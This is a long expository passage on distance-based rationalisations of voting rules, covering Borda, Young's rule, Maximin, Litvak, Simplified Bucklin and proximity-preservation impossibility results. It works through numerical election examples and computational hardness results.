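The last row corrects Elkind and colleagues, who list U with Sertel's distance as a rationale for Borda. Exchanging the top two candidates makes the rankings differ as far down as position 2, so moving a candidate from second place to first gives a distance of 2. Moving one from third place to first gives 3, only 1 more, whereas Borda's steps are equal. Suppose that five voters rank a>b>c and three rank b>c>a. Borda elects b by 11 points to 10. Under Sertel's distance, putting a first on every ballot changes three ballots by 3 each, 9 in all, and putting b first changes five ballots by 2 each, 10 in all, so a wins.

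Rank monotonicity is also necessary. Suppose that a ballot is at distance 1 from its exact reversal and at distance 2 from every other ranking. This function obeys all four axioms and treats the candidates alike, but moving a candidate to the top requires a distance of 2 from second place and only 1 from third. In the nine-voter election, the scores of a, b and c are then 5, 14 and 8. Candidate a wins, partly because five voters rank her last, and b does worst although nobody ranks her last.

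The 2015 version also covers M, the class of majority consensus. A candidate then needs only a majority of first places, and the shortest way to get it is to change the ballots that already give her the most points. With nine voters, her score depends on the points from her best five ballots. Under the swap distance, the best five Borda scores of a, b and c add up to 8, 7 and 8 in the nine-voter election, which explains the tie between a and c found earlier.

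Young had already characterised scoring rules by axioms in 1975. The main axiom was consistency, which requires that if two electorates have some winners in common, they elect exactly those winners when they vote together. The distance version adds an interpretation of the points. Someone who prefers 3, 1 and 0 points to 2, 1 and 0 is claiming that moving from second place to first is twice as large a change as moving from third to second.

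### Why veto needs a pseudodistance

With three candidates, veto gives one point each for first and second place and none for third, so in the proof β₂ must equal β₁, which is 0. But a ballot with x second is never identical to a ballot with x first, so any true distance between them is positive, and so is β₂. Veto therefore fits only if we allow a pseudodistance, under which a>b>c and b>a>c are at distance zero. This implies that a voter who changes her favourite from a to b has not changed her mind, which is a strange thing for a supporter of veto to believe. The same problem affects every rule that gives first and second place equal points, such as one that awards a point to each of a voter's top two candidates out of four.

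Positions below first can have equal points. Plurality gives nothing for second or third place, so the distance built from its points puts a>b>c and a>c>b at distance zero from each other. Raising every zero distance between different rankings to a small positive number fixes this. The distance from a ballot to the nearest ranking with a given candidate on top stays the same, because a voter who already ranks her first need not change anything. So a scoring rule has a true distance of this kind exactly when first place is worth more than second.

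Lerer and Nitzan divided the rules differently, linking those with strictly decreasing points, such as Borda, to distances they considered reasonable. For scoring rules in general, they used "quasi-metrics", functions that satisfy only some of the axioms.

They also considered a weighted version of the swap distance, in which the cost of a swap depends on where on the ballot it happens. If exchanging the candidates in positions j−1 and j costs α_{j−1} − α_j, then moving a candidate from position k to the top costs

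(α_{k−1} − α_k) + … + (α₂ − α₃) + (α₁ − α₂) = α₁ − α_k,

because all the terms in between cancel. Can later developed this approach and showed that closeness to unanimity under weighted swap distances produces every scoring rule apart from degenerate cases. It preserves the idea of counting swaps and lets people disagree about which swaps matter most. For plurality, only the swap that changes the favourite costs anything.

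### Can close elections always have close outcomes?

All these results use the distance between profiles to find a winner. One might also want the outcome to respect that distance, so that a small change in the ballots never has a larger effect than a big one. In *Metric rationalisation of social choice functions according to principles of social choice*, the economist Nick Baigent (1987) developed two general concepts of rationalisation by distances and found necessary and sufficient conditions for each. In another 1987 paper, in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, he proved that no reasonable procedure can produce outcomes that fully respect the distance between profiles.

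The question came from Graciela Chichilnisky's work on preferences that vary continuously. *Topological Social Choice* (Lauwers, 1999) summarises her result with Geoffrey Heal. A continuous procedure that treats voters alike and respects unanimity exists for every number of voters only if the space of possible preferences has no holes, in a precise topological sense. Continuity doesn't help distinguish between procedures for ranking a few candidates, because any two rankings are either the same or different, so every procedure counts as continuous.

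Baigent replaced continuity with a condition he called proximity preservation. If profile y is closer to profile x than profile z is, then the collective ranking F(y) must be no further from F(x) than F(z) is. Baigent measured the distance between profiles by adding up the changes in each voter's ranking. He proved that no procedure can meet this condition while also being anonymous (ignoring who cast which ballot) and respecting unanimity (adopting any ranking that all voters share).

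Eckert and Lane (2002) gave a short proof of a stronger version in *Anonymity, ordinal preference proximity and imposed social choices*. Suppose Ann and Bob submit rankings at distance t from each other. If Ann copies Bob's ballot, the profile changes by t. If they exchange ballots, it changes by 2t. An anonymous procedure gives the same outcome after an exchange. By proximity preservation, the smaller change of t cannot change the outcome either, so copying another voter's ballot never affects the outcome.

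Suppose eight voters submit a>b>c and one submits b>c>a. If the lone voter copies one of the others, all nine agree on a>b>c. If the others instead copy her one at a time, all nine agree on b>c>a. No step changes the outcome, so the two unanimous profiles have the same outcome, and the procedure cannot respect unanimity in both. The same reasoning applies to any profile, so the procedure must return the same outcome whatever the ballots contain.

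The proof also deals with an objection that Eckert and Lane raise to Baigent's measure. Adding up distances across voters assumes that one voter's swap counts as much as another's, which is as doubtful as comparing their levels of happiness. But their argument requires only that a change is larger if some voter moves further and none moves less. The objection is stronger against the scoring-rule theorem, which requires the sum.

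Dropping anonymity does little to avoid the conflict. Huang (2004), *Is proximity preservation rational in social choice theory?*, proved that with three or more voters, proximity preservation conflicts even with a much weaker requirement than respect for unanimity: that every possible outcome results from some unanimous profile. With two voters, the two conditions are compatible only if all preferences are equally far apart and the outcome depends on one voter alone. Huang also noticed an apparent gap in Baigent's own proof for odd numbers of voters.

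Similar theorems hold in other settings. *Preservation of Proximity and Merging Functions* contains one for elections in which the winner must have received at least one vote. Duddy and Piggins (2011), in *The proximity condition*, required that the outcome not move away from one person's view when the profile moves closer to it. They considered procedures for merging individual values into one. Among those whose results do not depend on the scale and zero point of measurement, only dictatorships meet this requirement.

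These results could mean that good procedures are inevitably erratic, or that proximity preservation is the wrong requirement. Huang leans towards the second reading, because his proof is pure geometry and uses almost nothing about voting. The nine-voter election supports this reading. Under plurality, a wins with four first places. If the two b>c>a voters exchange b and c, one swap each, c wins with five. If instead three of the a>b>c voters exchange ballots with the three c>b>a voters, the profile changes by 18 swaps, and a still wins. This is hard to fault, because the larger change only alters who holds which opinion, and a fair rule should ignore that.

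In *Proximity Preservation in an Anonymous Framework*, Eckert (2004) reformulated proximity preservation with a distance that, like an anonymous voting rule, ignores which voter cast which ballot. He still found a conflict, this time with a very weak requirement that changes by pivotal voters can sometimes offset each other.

For distance rationalisation, the theorem means that no choice of consensus class and distance will remove every sudden change of winner. Some profiles that are close together will still have different winners, even though profiles much further apart can share one.

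### Nitzan's defence of unanimity

Nitzan replied in the same journal with *More on the Preservation of Preference Proximity and Anonymous Social Choice* (1989), which showed that, near unanimous profiles, proximity preservation is compatible with anonymity and respect for unanimity. Under plurality, for example, if nine voters all rank a first and any four of them change their ballots, a keeps five first places and still wins. The winner never changes within that range, so small changes cannot have larger effects than big ones. Baigent's response, *Some Further Remarks on Preference Proximity* (1989), immediately follows Nitzan's reply in the journal.

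Nitzan's result shows that a rule can be stable where agreement is strong, which suits distance rationalisation because it starts from agreement. But people have the least reason to argue about the rule in those elections. Mahajne, Nitzan and Volij (2014) found that every scoring rule elects the Condorcet winner if the voters' consensus is strong enough, in a sense they make precise. Baigent's theorem still applies in closer elections, where Borda and plurality can elect different winners.

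Nitzan's 2010 defence of unanimity as the benchmark relies on Saari's view that the impossibility theorems arise from discarding information about voters' full rankings. Scoring rules keep that information, since a candidate's points depend on her place in the whole ranking. But Dodgson's rule also keeps it, because it counts swaps on complete ballots, and its benchmark is the Condorcet class. Saari's view therefore supports measuring how far whole ballots must change, but Nitzan needs a separate argument for measuring from unanimity.

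## Meskanen and Nurmi's catalogue and the error about Young's rule, 2004–2012

The Finnish political scientist Hannu Nurmi started from the rules, whereas Nitzan had started from a benchmark and looked for the rules that follow from it. *A Comparison of Some Distance-Based Choice Rules in Ranking Environments* (Nurmi 2004) describes the methods of Borda, Dodgson, Kemeny and Litvak, each by a goal state and a way of measuring the distance to it. Nurmi thought such methods suited committees of experts, who often want to know how much they disagree as well as what to choose, because the distance to the goal state measures their disagreement. In the nine-voter election, for example, the Kemeny ranking b>c>a contradicts 11 of the 27 pairwise judgements in the ballots (three per voter).

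Tommi Meskanen, who had devised one of the examples in Nurmi's paper, then helped him extend the list by going through the known rules one by one in publications of 2006 and 2008. Elkind and colleagues later called it the most complete list to date. Besides plurality, Borda, Dodgson and Kemeny, it covers Copeland, Slater, Litvak, veto, STV and Young's rule.

Given the 1986 theorem, the value of each entry depends on how natural its consensus class and distance are, and some entries use much more natural ones than others.

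### Copeland and Slater

The Copeland rule elects the candidate who wins the most head-to-head votes, with a tie counting as half a win. Slater's rule finds the ranking that contradicts the fewest head-to-head majorities and elects its top candidate. Both ignore the size of a majority, so a 5–4 win counts the same as a 9–0 win.

The distance behind both rules compares only the majority verdicts of two profiles. Hadjibeyli and Wilson define it by recording each head-to-head contest as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, and adding up the differences between the two profiles. Every contest with opposite winners in the two profiles adds the same amount, and a contest tied in only one of them adds half as much.

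With this distance, the Condorcet class C gives Copeland. To make x the Condorcet winner, we have to reverse every contest that she loses and can leave all the others alone, so the candidate with the fewest defeats is the closest. (This assumes a large enough electorate, since a handful of voters cannot produce every possible pattern of majority verdicts.)

Strong unanimity, S, gives Slater's rule. If all voters submit the same ranking, every majority result must agree with it, so we may also have to reverse contests between x's rivals. Suppose that a beats b and c, b beats c and d, c beats d, and d beats a. Under Copeland, a and b tie with two wins each. The ranking a>b>c>d contradicts only d's win over a. Any ranking with b on top contradicts a's win over b and at least one more result, because a, c and d form a cycle. Slater's rule therefore elects a alone. Copeland differs from Slater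 much as Borda differs from Kemeny, where the voters also had to agree on the order of the losers.

Hadjibeyli and Wilson's table pairs S with Copeland, which must be a slip. They correctly obtain Slater from a class in which there is a Condorcet winner, another once that winner is removed, and so on. In both that class and S, the majority verdicts always form a ranking, and this distance depends only on those verdicts.

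The consensus classes here are standard, but the distance is hard to accept as a measure of how far apart two electorates are. In the nine-voter election, b beats both rivals and c beats a, which matches the ranking b>c>a. The election is therefore at distance zero from one in which all nine voters submit b>c>a, although only two voters submitted that ranking in the original election. The distance is a very coarse pseudodistance. This may not matter to someone who thinks of an election as a tournament in which only wins count.

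### Litvak's median

Litvak's rule comes from a 1982 Russian book on the use of expert judgement. Like Kemeny's rule, it selects the common ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots, but it measures distance with Spearman's footrule, the total number of places that candidates move. Its consensus class is again S. Full agreement, a true distance and a simple sum over voters are among the most natural ingredients in the catalogue.

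The results are less appealing. In the nine-voter election the totals are as follows.

| Common ranking | From four a>b>c | From three c>b>a | From two b>c>a | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a>b>c | 0 | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| c>b>a | 16 | 0 | 4 | 20 |
| b>c>a | 16 | 6 | 0 | 22 |
| b>a>c | 8 | 12 | 4 | 24 |
| a>c>b | 8 | 12 | 8 | 28 |
| c>a>b | 16 | 6 | 8 | 30 |

Candidates a and c tie, and b loses, although she beats both head to head and wins under Borda, Dodgson and Kemeny. The footrule distance from a>b>c is 4 for both b>c>a and c>b>a, whereas the swap distances are 2 and 3. The footrule therefore doesn't count b>c>a as the smaller change for the four a>b>c voters.

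Nurmi found worse cases. If five voters rank a>b>c, three b>c>a and three c>b>a, Litvak's rule elects a, whom six of the eleven voters rank last. A candidate can also lose by gaining support. Suppose three voters rank a>b>c, four a>c>b, five b>c>a and three c>b>a. The ranking with the smallest total distance from the ballots is b>c>a, at 34, so b wins. Now the four a>c>b voters move b up from third place to second. Their old and new ballots are both at distance 4 from b>c>a, so its total stays at 34. The total for a>b>c falls from 40 to 32, and a wins.

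Although Litvak's rule is based on a natural class and a natural distance, it is also sensitive to voters who seem to cancel out. Nurmi starts with three voters who rank a>b>c, three who rank c>b>a and one who ranks b>c>a, and c wins. Adding three voters with a>c>b and three with the opposite ranking, b>c>a, makes b the winner. Of the four methods he compared, only Borda's is unaffected both by opposite pairs like these and by groups of voters whose rankings form a balanced cycle.

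### Veto and STV

Veto is harder to rationalise. Elkind and colleagues proved that no true distance links it to the consensus class U, so a rationalisation must either relax the requirements on the distance or use a different class.

If we keep U, we can use a pseudodistance that puts two ballots at distance 0 if they rank the same candidate last, and at distance 1 otherwise. A voter who does not rank x last can move her to the top without changing who comes last, so that ballot adds 0 to the score of x. The score of x is then the number of voters who rank her last, which is 5 for a, 0 for b and 4 for c in the nine-voter election. This mirrors the version of plurality that compares only the voters' favourites.

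If we keep a true distance, we can use the Hamming distance with a different class, the profiles in which exactly one candidate has no last places. When every candidate has at least one, the score of x is the number of ballots that rank her last, since changing those is necessary and sufficient. When several candidates have none, they tie and everyone else is further away. The weakness is the class. If five voters rank a>b>c and four rank c>b>a, b counts as the indisputable winner, although a has a majority of first places. If all nine voters submit a>b>c, there is no indisputable winner, because neither a nor b has a last place.

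For STV, Meskanen and Nurmi kept U as the class, so all the difficulty is in the distance. Elkind and colleagues note that this distance is not based on how much each voter's ranking changes, and that it is not obvious whether it can be computed efficiently. They describe the known rationales for STV as very complicated.

In the nine-voter election, STV elects c, so such a distance must place the ballots closer to unanimity behind c than behind b, although six of the nine voters prefer b to c. Four of those six rank a first, and STV never uses their second choices because a reaches the final round. Whether a voter's second choice matters thus depends on everyone else's ballots. If one c>b>a voter swaps c and b, c is eliminated first instead of b, and b beats a by five to four. A distance that adds up separate changes to each ballot is unlikely to reproduce this, and Elkind and colleagues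 later proved that no reasonable distance of that form does.

### Young's rule and the Hamming distance

Peyton Young, who also axiomatised Kemeny's method, proposed Young's rule in 1977. He compared an election to a problem in pattern recognition. When there is no Condorcet winner, his rule elects the candidate who is the Condorcet winner among the largest possible group of voters. A candidate's score is therefore the smallest number of voters we have to leave out to make her the Condorcet winner.

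Meskanen and Nurmi held that C and the Hamming distance give Young's rule. But the Hamming distance counts voters who change their ballots, while Young's rule counts voters who are removed.

Changing ballots and removing voters can easily look interchangeable, because they give the same rule with the other three classes. Under U, all the voters who do not rank x first must either switch to x or leave, and their number is the same either way, so both operations give plurality. Both also give plurality under M, and under S both elect the candidate at the top of the most common ballot.

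Under C they can differ. Suppose a voter ranks x below y and above z. If she drops out, x's margin over y rises by one vote and its margin over z falls by one. If she instead submits a new ballot with x on top, x's margin over y rises by two and its margin over z stays the same.

Elkind and colleagues reported the error at a conference in 2009. *Rationalizations of Condorcet-Consistent Rules via Distances of Hamming Type* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko 2018, first published in 2012) gives the full argument, with a counterexample of 29 voters and four candidates.

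| Voters | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 2 | a>b>c>d |
| 2 | a>c>d>b |
| 1 | a>b>d>c |
| 8 | b>c>a>d |
| 8 | c>d>a>b |
| 8 | d>b>a>c |

Candidate a loses to each of the others by 13 votes to 16. The others form a cycle in which b beats c by 19 to 10, c beats d by 20 to 9, and d beats b by 18 to 11. So there is no Condorcet winner.

To become the Condorcet winner, candidate a must turn a three-vote deficit against each of her three rivals into a lead of at least one vote. Each margin must improve by at least 4, or 12 in total. The five voters who already rank her first cannot improve her margins. Each of the other 24 ranks two rivals above her and one below.

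- If such a voter submits a new ballot with a on top, two margins improve by 2 and the third does not change. The total gain is 4, so a needs at least three replacements. Three are enough if we take one voter from each group of eight, after which a beats everyone by 15 to 14.
- If such a voter drops out, two margins improve by 1 and the third gets worse by 1. The total gain is only 1, so a needs at least 12 deletions. Four from each group of eight are enough, and a then beats everyone by 9 to 8.

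Candidate b loses only to d, by seven votes, so b's margin against d has to improve by 8. A replacement improves it by at most 2 and a deletion by at most 1, so b needs at least four replacements or eight deletions. Both numbers are achievable. For example, if the eight c>d>a>b voters are deleted, b beats d by 11 to 10 and still beats a and c. Candidates c and d each need more replacements and more deletions than b.

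So a wins if we count replacements (3 against 4), and b wins if we count deletions (8 against 12). The Hamming distance with C therefore does not give Young's rule. Elkind and colleagues could not match the rule it does give to any established one, and called it the voter replacement rule "until a better name for it is found".

The new rule has a short and natural rationale, but it makes an odd choice in this election. Candidate a loses to every rival and has the fewest first places. She wins because her defeats are so narrow that a few voters changing their ballots can reverse all of them at once. Nurmi had already shown that Dodgson's rule can make a similar choice. In his example, also with 29 voters, the winner loses to all three rivals by 14 to 15, and moving her from the bottom of one ballot to the top, which takes three swaps, reverses all three results. Starting from C guarantees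 that a Condorcet winner wins, but it doesn't prevent a candidate who loses to everyone from winning.

### Turning deletions into a distance

This left Young's rule without a rationale. Counting only deletions violates the symmetry axiom. Counting only additions does too, and in that case the repair is to count both additions and deletions.

That repair does not work for Young's rule, because adding voters is more effective than deleting them. A new voter who ranks x first improves x's margin over every rival by one. A deletion improves each margin by at most one and may make some worse. We can therefore replace every deletion with an addition and x will still win. If both operations count equally towards the distance, the result is a rule based on adding voters.

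A distance for Young's rule must be large when voters are added and still be symmetric. Elkind and colleagues achieved this by making the distance depend on the number of voters in the larger of the two profiles. If voters are deleted from a profile of 29, the larger profile has 29 voters, whereas if voters are added, it has at least 30. The distance is still symmetric because the larger profile is the same in both directions.

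Their first idea was to define the distance as the difference in the number of voters plus the square of the larger number. In the 29-voter election, the eight deletions that b needs would then give a distance of 8 + 29² = 849. But deleting three voters and adding three new ones keeps the number at 29 and gives a distance of only 0 + 29² = 841. Every candidate can win at distance 841 if we delete enough voters and add the same number, so all four tie.

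The final version has two parts. The first defines the length of a single step. A step is possible only between two profiles where one contains all the voters of the other, with the same ballots. If they differ by k voters and the larger has M voters, the length of the step is

2 − 1/(k + M² + 1).

The second part defines the distance between two profiles as the length of the shortest route between them, which may pass through any number of other profiles. This distance satisfies the triangle inequality because the routes compared include those through any third profile. It is symmetric because each step is equally long in both directions.

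Every step is longer than 1 and shorter than 2. A route with two or more steps is therefore always longer than a single step, which rules out mixtures of deletions and additions whenever one step will do. What remains is to compare single steps from a profile with n voters:

- Deleting k voters gives a denominator of k + n² + 1. It grows with k, so fewer deletions mean a shorter step. At least one voter must remain, so k is at most n − 1 and the denominator at most n² + n.
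- Adding even one voter gives a denominator of at least 1 + (n+1)² + 1 = n² + 2n + 3, which is larger. Every addition is therefore further away than every deletion.

Deleting voters is always enough to make some candidate the Condorcet winner, because we can delete everyone except one voter who ranks her first. The nearest profile in C is therefore always one that takes the fewest deletions to reach, and its winner wins under Young's rule.

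In the 29-voter election, b's score is 2 − 1/850, or about 1.998824, and a's is 2 − 1/854, or about 1.998829. The scores put the two candidates in the right order, but their sizes mean very little, because leaving out one voter gives a distance of about 1.998814 and leaving out 28 of the 29 gives about 1.998851. This distance is therefore no use for showing a committee how much it disagrees, which was Nurmi's purpose.

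Elkind and colleagues describe these distances as "fairly intuitive". That is a fair description of the idea of leaving out as few voters as possible, but less so of the formula, which is designed only to satisfy the axioms. Hadjibeyli and Wilson avoid the problem by dropping the symmetry requirement, so they can simply count deletions. They have a good argument for this: finding a winner only involves measuring from the actual profile to the consensus profiles, so the distance in the other direction never matters.

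### Adding voters gives Maximin

The rule based on adding voters turned out to be Maximin. A candidate's Maximin score is the number of voters who support her in her worst head-to-head contest, and the highest score wins.

Let t be that number for candidate x, and let n be the number of voters. Her strongest opponent has n − t supporters, and no other rival has more. Any voters we add should rank x first, and it does not matter how they rank the rest. After k additions, x has at least t + k supporters in every contest, and exactly t + k in the worst one. She is the Condorcet winner once t + k is greater than n − t, so if she is not the Condorcet winner already, she needs

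k = n − 2t + 1

new voters. The number falls as t rises, so the candidate who needs the fewest new voters is the Maximin winner. If there is already a Condorcet winner, she needs none and also has the highest Maximin score, because she has more than half the votes in every contest and each of her rivals has less than half in at least one. In the nine-voter election, b needs no new voters, a needs 9 − 8 + 1 = 2 and c needs 9 − 6 + 1 = 4.

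Here the distance can be the number of voters added and deleted, because deletions are never better than additions. The 29-voter election then has three sets of scores, all measured from the same consensus class.

| Candidate | Replacements needed | Deletions needed | Additions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| b | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| c | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| d | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Rule | Voter replacement | Young | Maximin |

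Maximin and the voter replacement rule both elect a here, who loses to every other candidate. Candidates b, c and d each lose to only one rival, so deleting a voter helps each of them as much as adding one does. Candidate a has three defeats to reverse, and a deletion that helps her against two rivals hurts her against the third.

Maximin can also be rationalised without adding or removing voters. Hadjibeyli and Wilson list it under C with a distance that adds up the changes in all the head-to-head margins, but this distance gives a different rule. In the 29-voter election, b has to improve one margin by 8 and a has to improve three by 4 each, so b is closer, with a total of 8 against 12. If we use the largest change instead of the sum, b scores 8 and a scores 4, so a wins, as under Maximin.

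### Which of the three are hard to compute

Maximin is easy to compute. With 100 candidates and 1,000 voters, a computer compares 4,950 pairs of candidates on each ballot, or about five million pairs in all, which takes a moment. The calculation is short because we know in advance that the voters to add should rank x first.

For the other two rules, we must choose which voters to remove. Removing a voter helps x only against rivals the voter ranks above x, so the best choice depends on the combination of voters' rankings. There are more than 10⁸⁴ ways to choose 50 voters out of 1,000. Jörg Rothe, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2003 that finding the winner under Young's rule belongs to the same class of very hard problems as finding the Dodgson or Kemeny winner.

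Elkind and colleagues proved that the voter replacement rule is NP-hard, and think it likely that it belongs to that class too. Their proof uses vertex cover, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether we can pick k points in a network of points and links so that every link ends at one or more of them. They turn each link into a candidate and each point into a voter, and add some further voters and candidates. One candidate, p, is a single vote short of beating each link candidate. The voter for a point ranks above p only the candidates for links that end at that point, so replacing that voter gives p the vote she needs against exactly those candidates.

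Three extra candidates ensure that p can become the Condorcet winner with k replacements only if all k replaced voters stand for points. Candidate p needs k more votes against each of the three, so each replacement must gain her a vote against all three, and only the voters who stand for points rank all three above her. She can therefore become the Condorcet winner with k replacements exactly when k points cover every link. Another extra candidate needs exactly k replacements, and everyone else apart from p needs more. So p is among the winners if and only if the network has a cover of k points, and a fast method for finding the winners would also solve vertex cover.

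The difficulty depends on having many candidates. Piotr Faliszewski, Edith Hemaspaandra and Lane Hemaspaandra, who had briefly considered the same rule in 2009 as a variant of Dodgson's, showed that an efficient method exists for any fixed number of candidates. Voters with identical ballots are interchangeable, so we only have to decide how many of each kind to replace. With four candidates there are at most 24 kinds of ballot, however many people vote.

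## Votewise distances and the rules they cannot produce, 2009–2015

Elkind and colleagues concluded from their 2010 theorem about almost every voting rule that someone had to specify which distances are natural. They learned only later, from a reviewer of their 2015 journal article, that the theorem was already known.

In an early draft of the article, Elkind and colleagues give a further reason to distrust the theorem's distances, which is that they can be hard to compute. For Kemeny's rule with the class S, the theorem's distance between an election and a profile in which every voter submits the same ranking, with x on top, is 1 if x wins the election and 2 if she does not. If a computer could work out this distance quickly, it could find a winner with one comparison per candidate. Finding a Kemeny winner is NP-hard, so the distance must be hard to compute too. The swap distance rationalises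 the same rule with the same class, and a computer can work it out quickly.

### Building a distance voter by voter

Elkind and colleagues wanted distances that depend on the ballots in a simple and transparent way. To build what they call a votewise distance, we choose a distance d between rankings and measure how far each voter's ballot moves. With n voters this gives a list of n numbers, which we combine into one with a norm N:

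D(R, R′) = N(d(u₁, v₁), d(u₂, v₂), …, d(uₙ, vₙ)).

A norm measures the size of a list of numbers. It is zero only if every entry is zero. Multiplying every entry by a positive number multiplies the norm by the same number. And if we add two lists entry by entry, the norm of the result is never larger than the two norms added together. The best-known examples are the p-norms:

N(x₁, …, xₙ) = (|x₁|ᵖ + … + |xₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

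With p = 1, the ℓp norm is the sum used for Borda, Kemeny and Dodgson. With p = 2, it is the Euclidean norm, the formula for straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest entry counts for more, and the limit is the maximum norm, which depends only on that entry.

The table gives the scores in the nine-voter election for the class U and the swap distance.

| Norm | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
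|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Euclidean | 4.47 | 2.65 | 4.24 |
| Maximum | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Candidate b wins under all three. Candidates a and c each need ten swaps. For a, five voters make two swaps each, while for c the swaps are spread over six voters, two of whom make only one. The Euclidean norm penalises large individual changes, so it ranks c ahead of a.

With U and a distance that treats all candidates alike, every finite p gives a scoring rule. Minimising a p-th root is the same as minimising what is under it, so a candidate's score is a sum of p-th powers, one per ballot, each depending only on her position on that ballot. In the example with p = 2, first, second and third place add 0, 1 and 4 to this sum, which is equivalent to awarding 4, 3 and 0 points.

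In the draft, Elkind and colleagues did not know how to rationalise a given scoring rule with p greater than 1. For any rule that has a rationale with the sum, we can simply replace each distance between rankings by its p-th root, which still obeys the four axioms. The p-norm then raises these roots to the power p, adds them up and takes the p-th root of the total, so it orders profiles exactly as the sum did. The 2015 article notes that every votewise rationale known for a common rule uses either the sum or the maximum, for no obvious reason. Part of the reason may be that a p-norm between the two adds nothing for a rule that already has a rationale with the sum.

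A norm must also never decrease when an entry in a list of non-negative numbers increases, a property that the definition leaves out. Elkind and colleagues call this monotonicity in the positive orthant, and all p-norms have it. They state that any norm turns a distance between rankings into a distance between profiles, but without monotonicity the triangle inequality can fail. Suppose there are two voters and we use the discrete distance with the norm N(x, y) = |x + y| + 10|x − y|. Changing one ballot gives the list (1, 0) and a distance of 11, while changing both gives (1, 1) and a distance of 2. If we change both ballots, then change both again so that only one returns to its original ranking, the two steps total 4, but the direct distance between the first and last profiles is 11.

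### A catalogue of votewise rules

The table follows the 2015 catalogue but leaves out its faulty pairing of Borda with Sertel's distance and adds the more recent Squared Kemeny rule. The largest displacement is the greatest number of places that any one candidate moves between two rankings.

| Rule | Consensus class | Distance between rankings | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | U or M | Discrete | Sum |
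| Plurality | S | Rotation distance (explained below) | Sum |
| Borda | U | Swap, or Spearman's footrule | Sum |
| Any scoring rule with first place worth more than second | U | Based on the rule's points | Sum |
| Threshold | U | Swap | Maximum |
| M-Borda | M | Swap | Sum |
| Simplified Bucklin | M | Sertel, largest displacement or swap | Maximum |
| Kemeny | S | Swap | Sum |
| Squared Kemeny | S | Swap | Euclidean |
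| Litvak | S | Spearman's footrule | Sum |
| Dodgson | C | Swap | Sum |
| Dodgson∞ | C | Swap | Maximum |
| Voter replacement | C | Discrete | Sum |

Eight of these rules can be rationalised with the swap distance, and they differ only in the consensus class and the norm. Before Elkind and colleagues, all the votewise rationales in the literature used the sum as the norm.

### What the maximum does

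With U and the maximum norm, a candidate's score is the largest distance any one ballot must move to put her first. Counted in swaps, this is one less than her worst position on any ballot, so the winner is the candidate whose worst position is best. This is the Threshold rule, which Elkind and colleagues trace to a 2010 paper by Fuad Aleskerov and colleagues. In the nine-voter election, b wins because she is never ranked below second, while a and c each come last on some ballots.

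Because the maximum depends only on the largest distance for any one voter, a single voter can determine the winner. If 99 voters rank a>b>c and one ranks b>c>a, the worst position of a is third and that of b is second, so b wins although 99 of the 100 voters prefer a. In a large electorate, usually at least one voter ranks each candidate last, and then all the candidates tie.

The maximum is less extreme with the class M, because nearly half of the voters need not move at all. The resulting rule is Simplified Bucklin. It first counts only first places, then the top two places, then the top three, and so on, until at least one candidate appears in the counted places on more than half of the ballots. Every such candidate wins, whereas the full Bucklin rule elects only those who appear there on the most ballots. In the nine-voter election, nobody has five first places. In the top two places,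 b appears on all nine ballots, c on five and a on four, so b and c both win.

Elkind and colleagues knew of no rationale for Simplified Bucklin before they found this one, which uses Sertel's distance, the last position at which two rankings differ. If a voter ranks x in position k, below first, any ranking with x on top differs from this ballot at position k, so the distance is at least k. Moving x to the top and shifting the candidates above her down by one changes nothing below position k, so the nearest such ranking is at distance exactly k. If no ballot may move by more than k, we can put x first only on ballots that already rank her in the top k, and we need more than half of the ballots. The score of x is therefore the smallest k for which a majority ranks her in the top k, or 0 if she already has a majority of first places. The candidates with the lowest score are the Simplified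 Bucklin winners. In the nine-voter election, a scores 3 and b and c score 2.

The same reasoning works for any distance that treats the candidates alike and increases with each position a candidate must climb to reach the top. The swap distance meets both conditions, though the 2015 catalogue does not list it for this rule. Simplified Bucklin thus differs from the Threshold rule only in its class and from M-Borda only in its norm. In the nine-voter election, the norm changes which candidate comes last. Under M, the sum puts b last, with three swaps against two. But b's three swaps fall on three different ballots, so the maximum is one for b and two for a, which puts a last.

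### Plurality from identical rankings

In *Good Rationalizations of Voting Rules*, Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko found a votewise distance that produces plurality from strong unanimity (S). This is surprising because S requires the voters to agree on the whole ranking, while plurality ignores everything below first place.

The distance uses rotations of rankings. Repeatedly moving the top candidate of a ranking to the bottom gives a group of rankings that are rotations of one another. With three candidates there are two groups. One contains a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b, and the other contains a>c>b, c>b>a and b>a>c. To get the distance between two rankings, we add 1 if their top candidates differ and another 1 if they are in different groups.

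The score of x is the sum of these distances from the ballots to a common ranking with x on top. The first part adds up to the number of voters who do not rank x first, and the second to the number of voters outside the common ranking's group. Every group contains exactly one ranking with x on top, so every candidate can use the largest group, and the second part is then the same for all of them. The result therefore depends only on first places, as under plurality. In the nine-voter election, six ballots belong to the first group and three to the second, so the scores are 5 + 3 = 8 for a, 7 + 3 = 10 for b and 6 + 3 = 9 for c.

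This distance obeys all four axioms and treats the candidates alike, but it is a strange measure of disagreement. It puts a>b>c at distance 1 from c>a>b, where the last choice has become the favourite, but at distance 2 from b>a>c, where only the top two have changed places. Votewise distances can therefore be as contrived as the ones they were meant to replace. The nearest common ranking also need not order the losers by first places. If two voters rank a>c>b and one ranks b>c>a, the order by first places is a>b>c, but a>c>b is closer to these ballots in total whichever distance we choose, by the triangle inequality.

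Borda does not fit S even with a contrived distance. For three candidates, a distance that treats all candidates alike is just four numbers.

| From a>b>c to | What changes | Distance | Swap distance | Rotation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b>a>c | The top two change places | t | 1 | 2 |
| a>c>b | The bottom two change places | e | 1 | 1 |
| b>c>a or c>a>b | Rotation | r | 2 | 1 |
| c>b>a | Full reversal | f | 3 | 2 |

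Suppose that some choice of these numbers, together with S and the sum, gives the Borda rule. Let k voters rank a>c>b and k rank b>c>a. All three candidates then have equal Borda scores, so one more voter decides the election.

- If she submits c>a>b, c must win. The common ranking c>a>b then has to be closer than a>c>b, so k(t + r) < kf + t.
- If she submits a>c>b, a must win. Now a>c>b has to be closer than c>a>b, so kf < k(t + r) + t.

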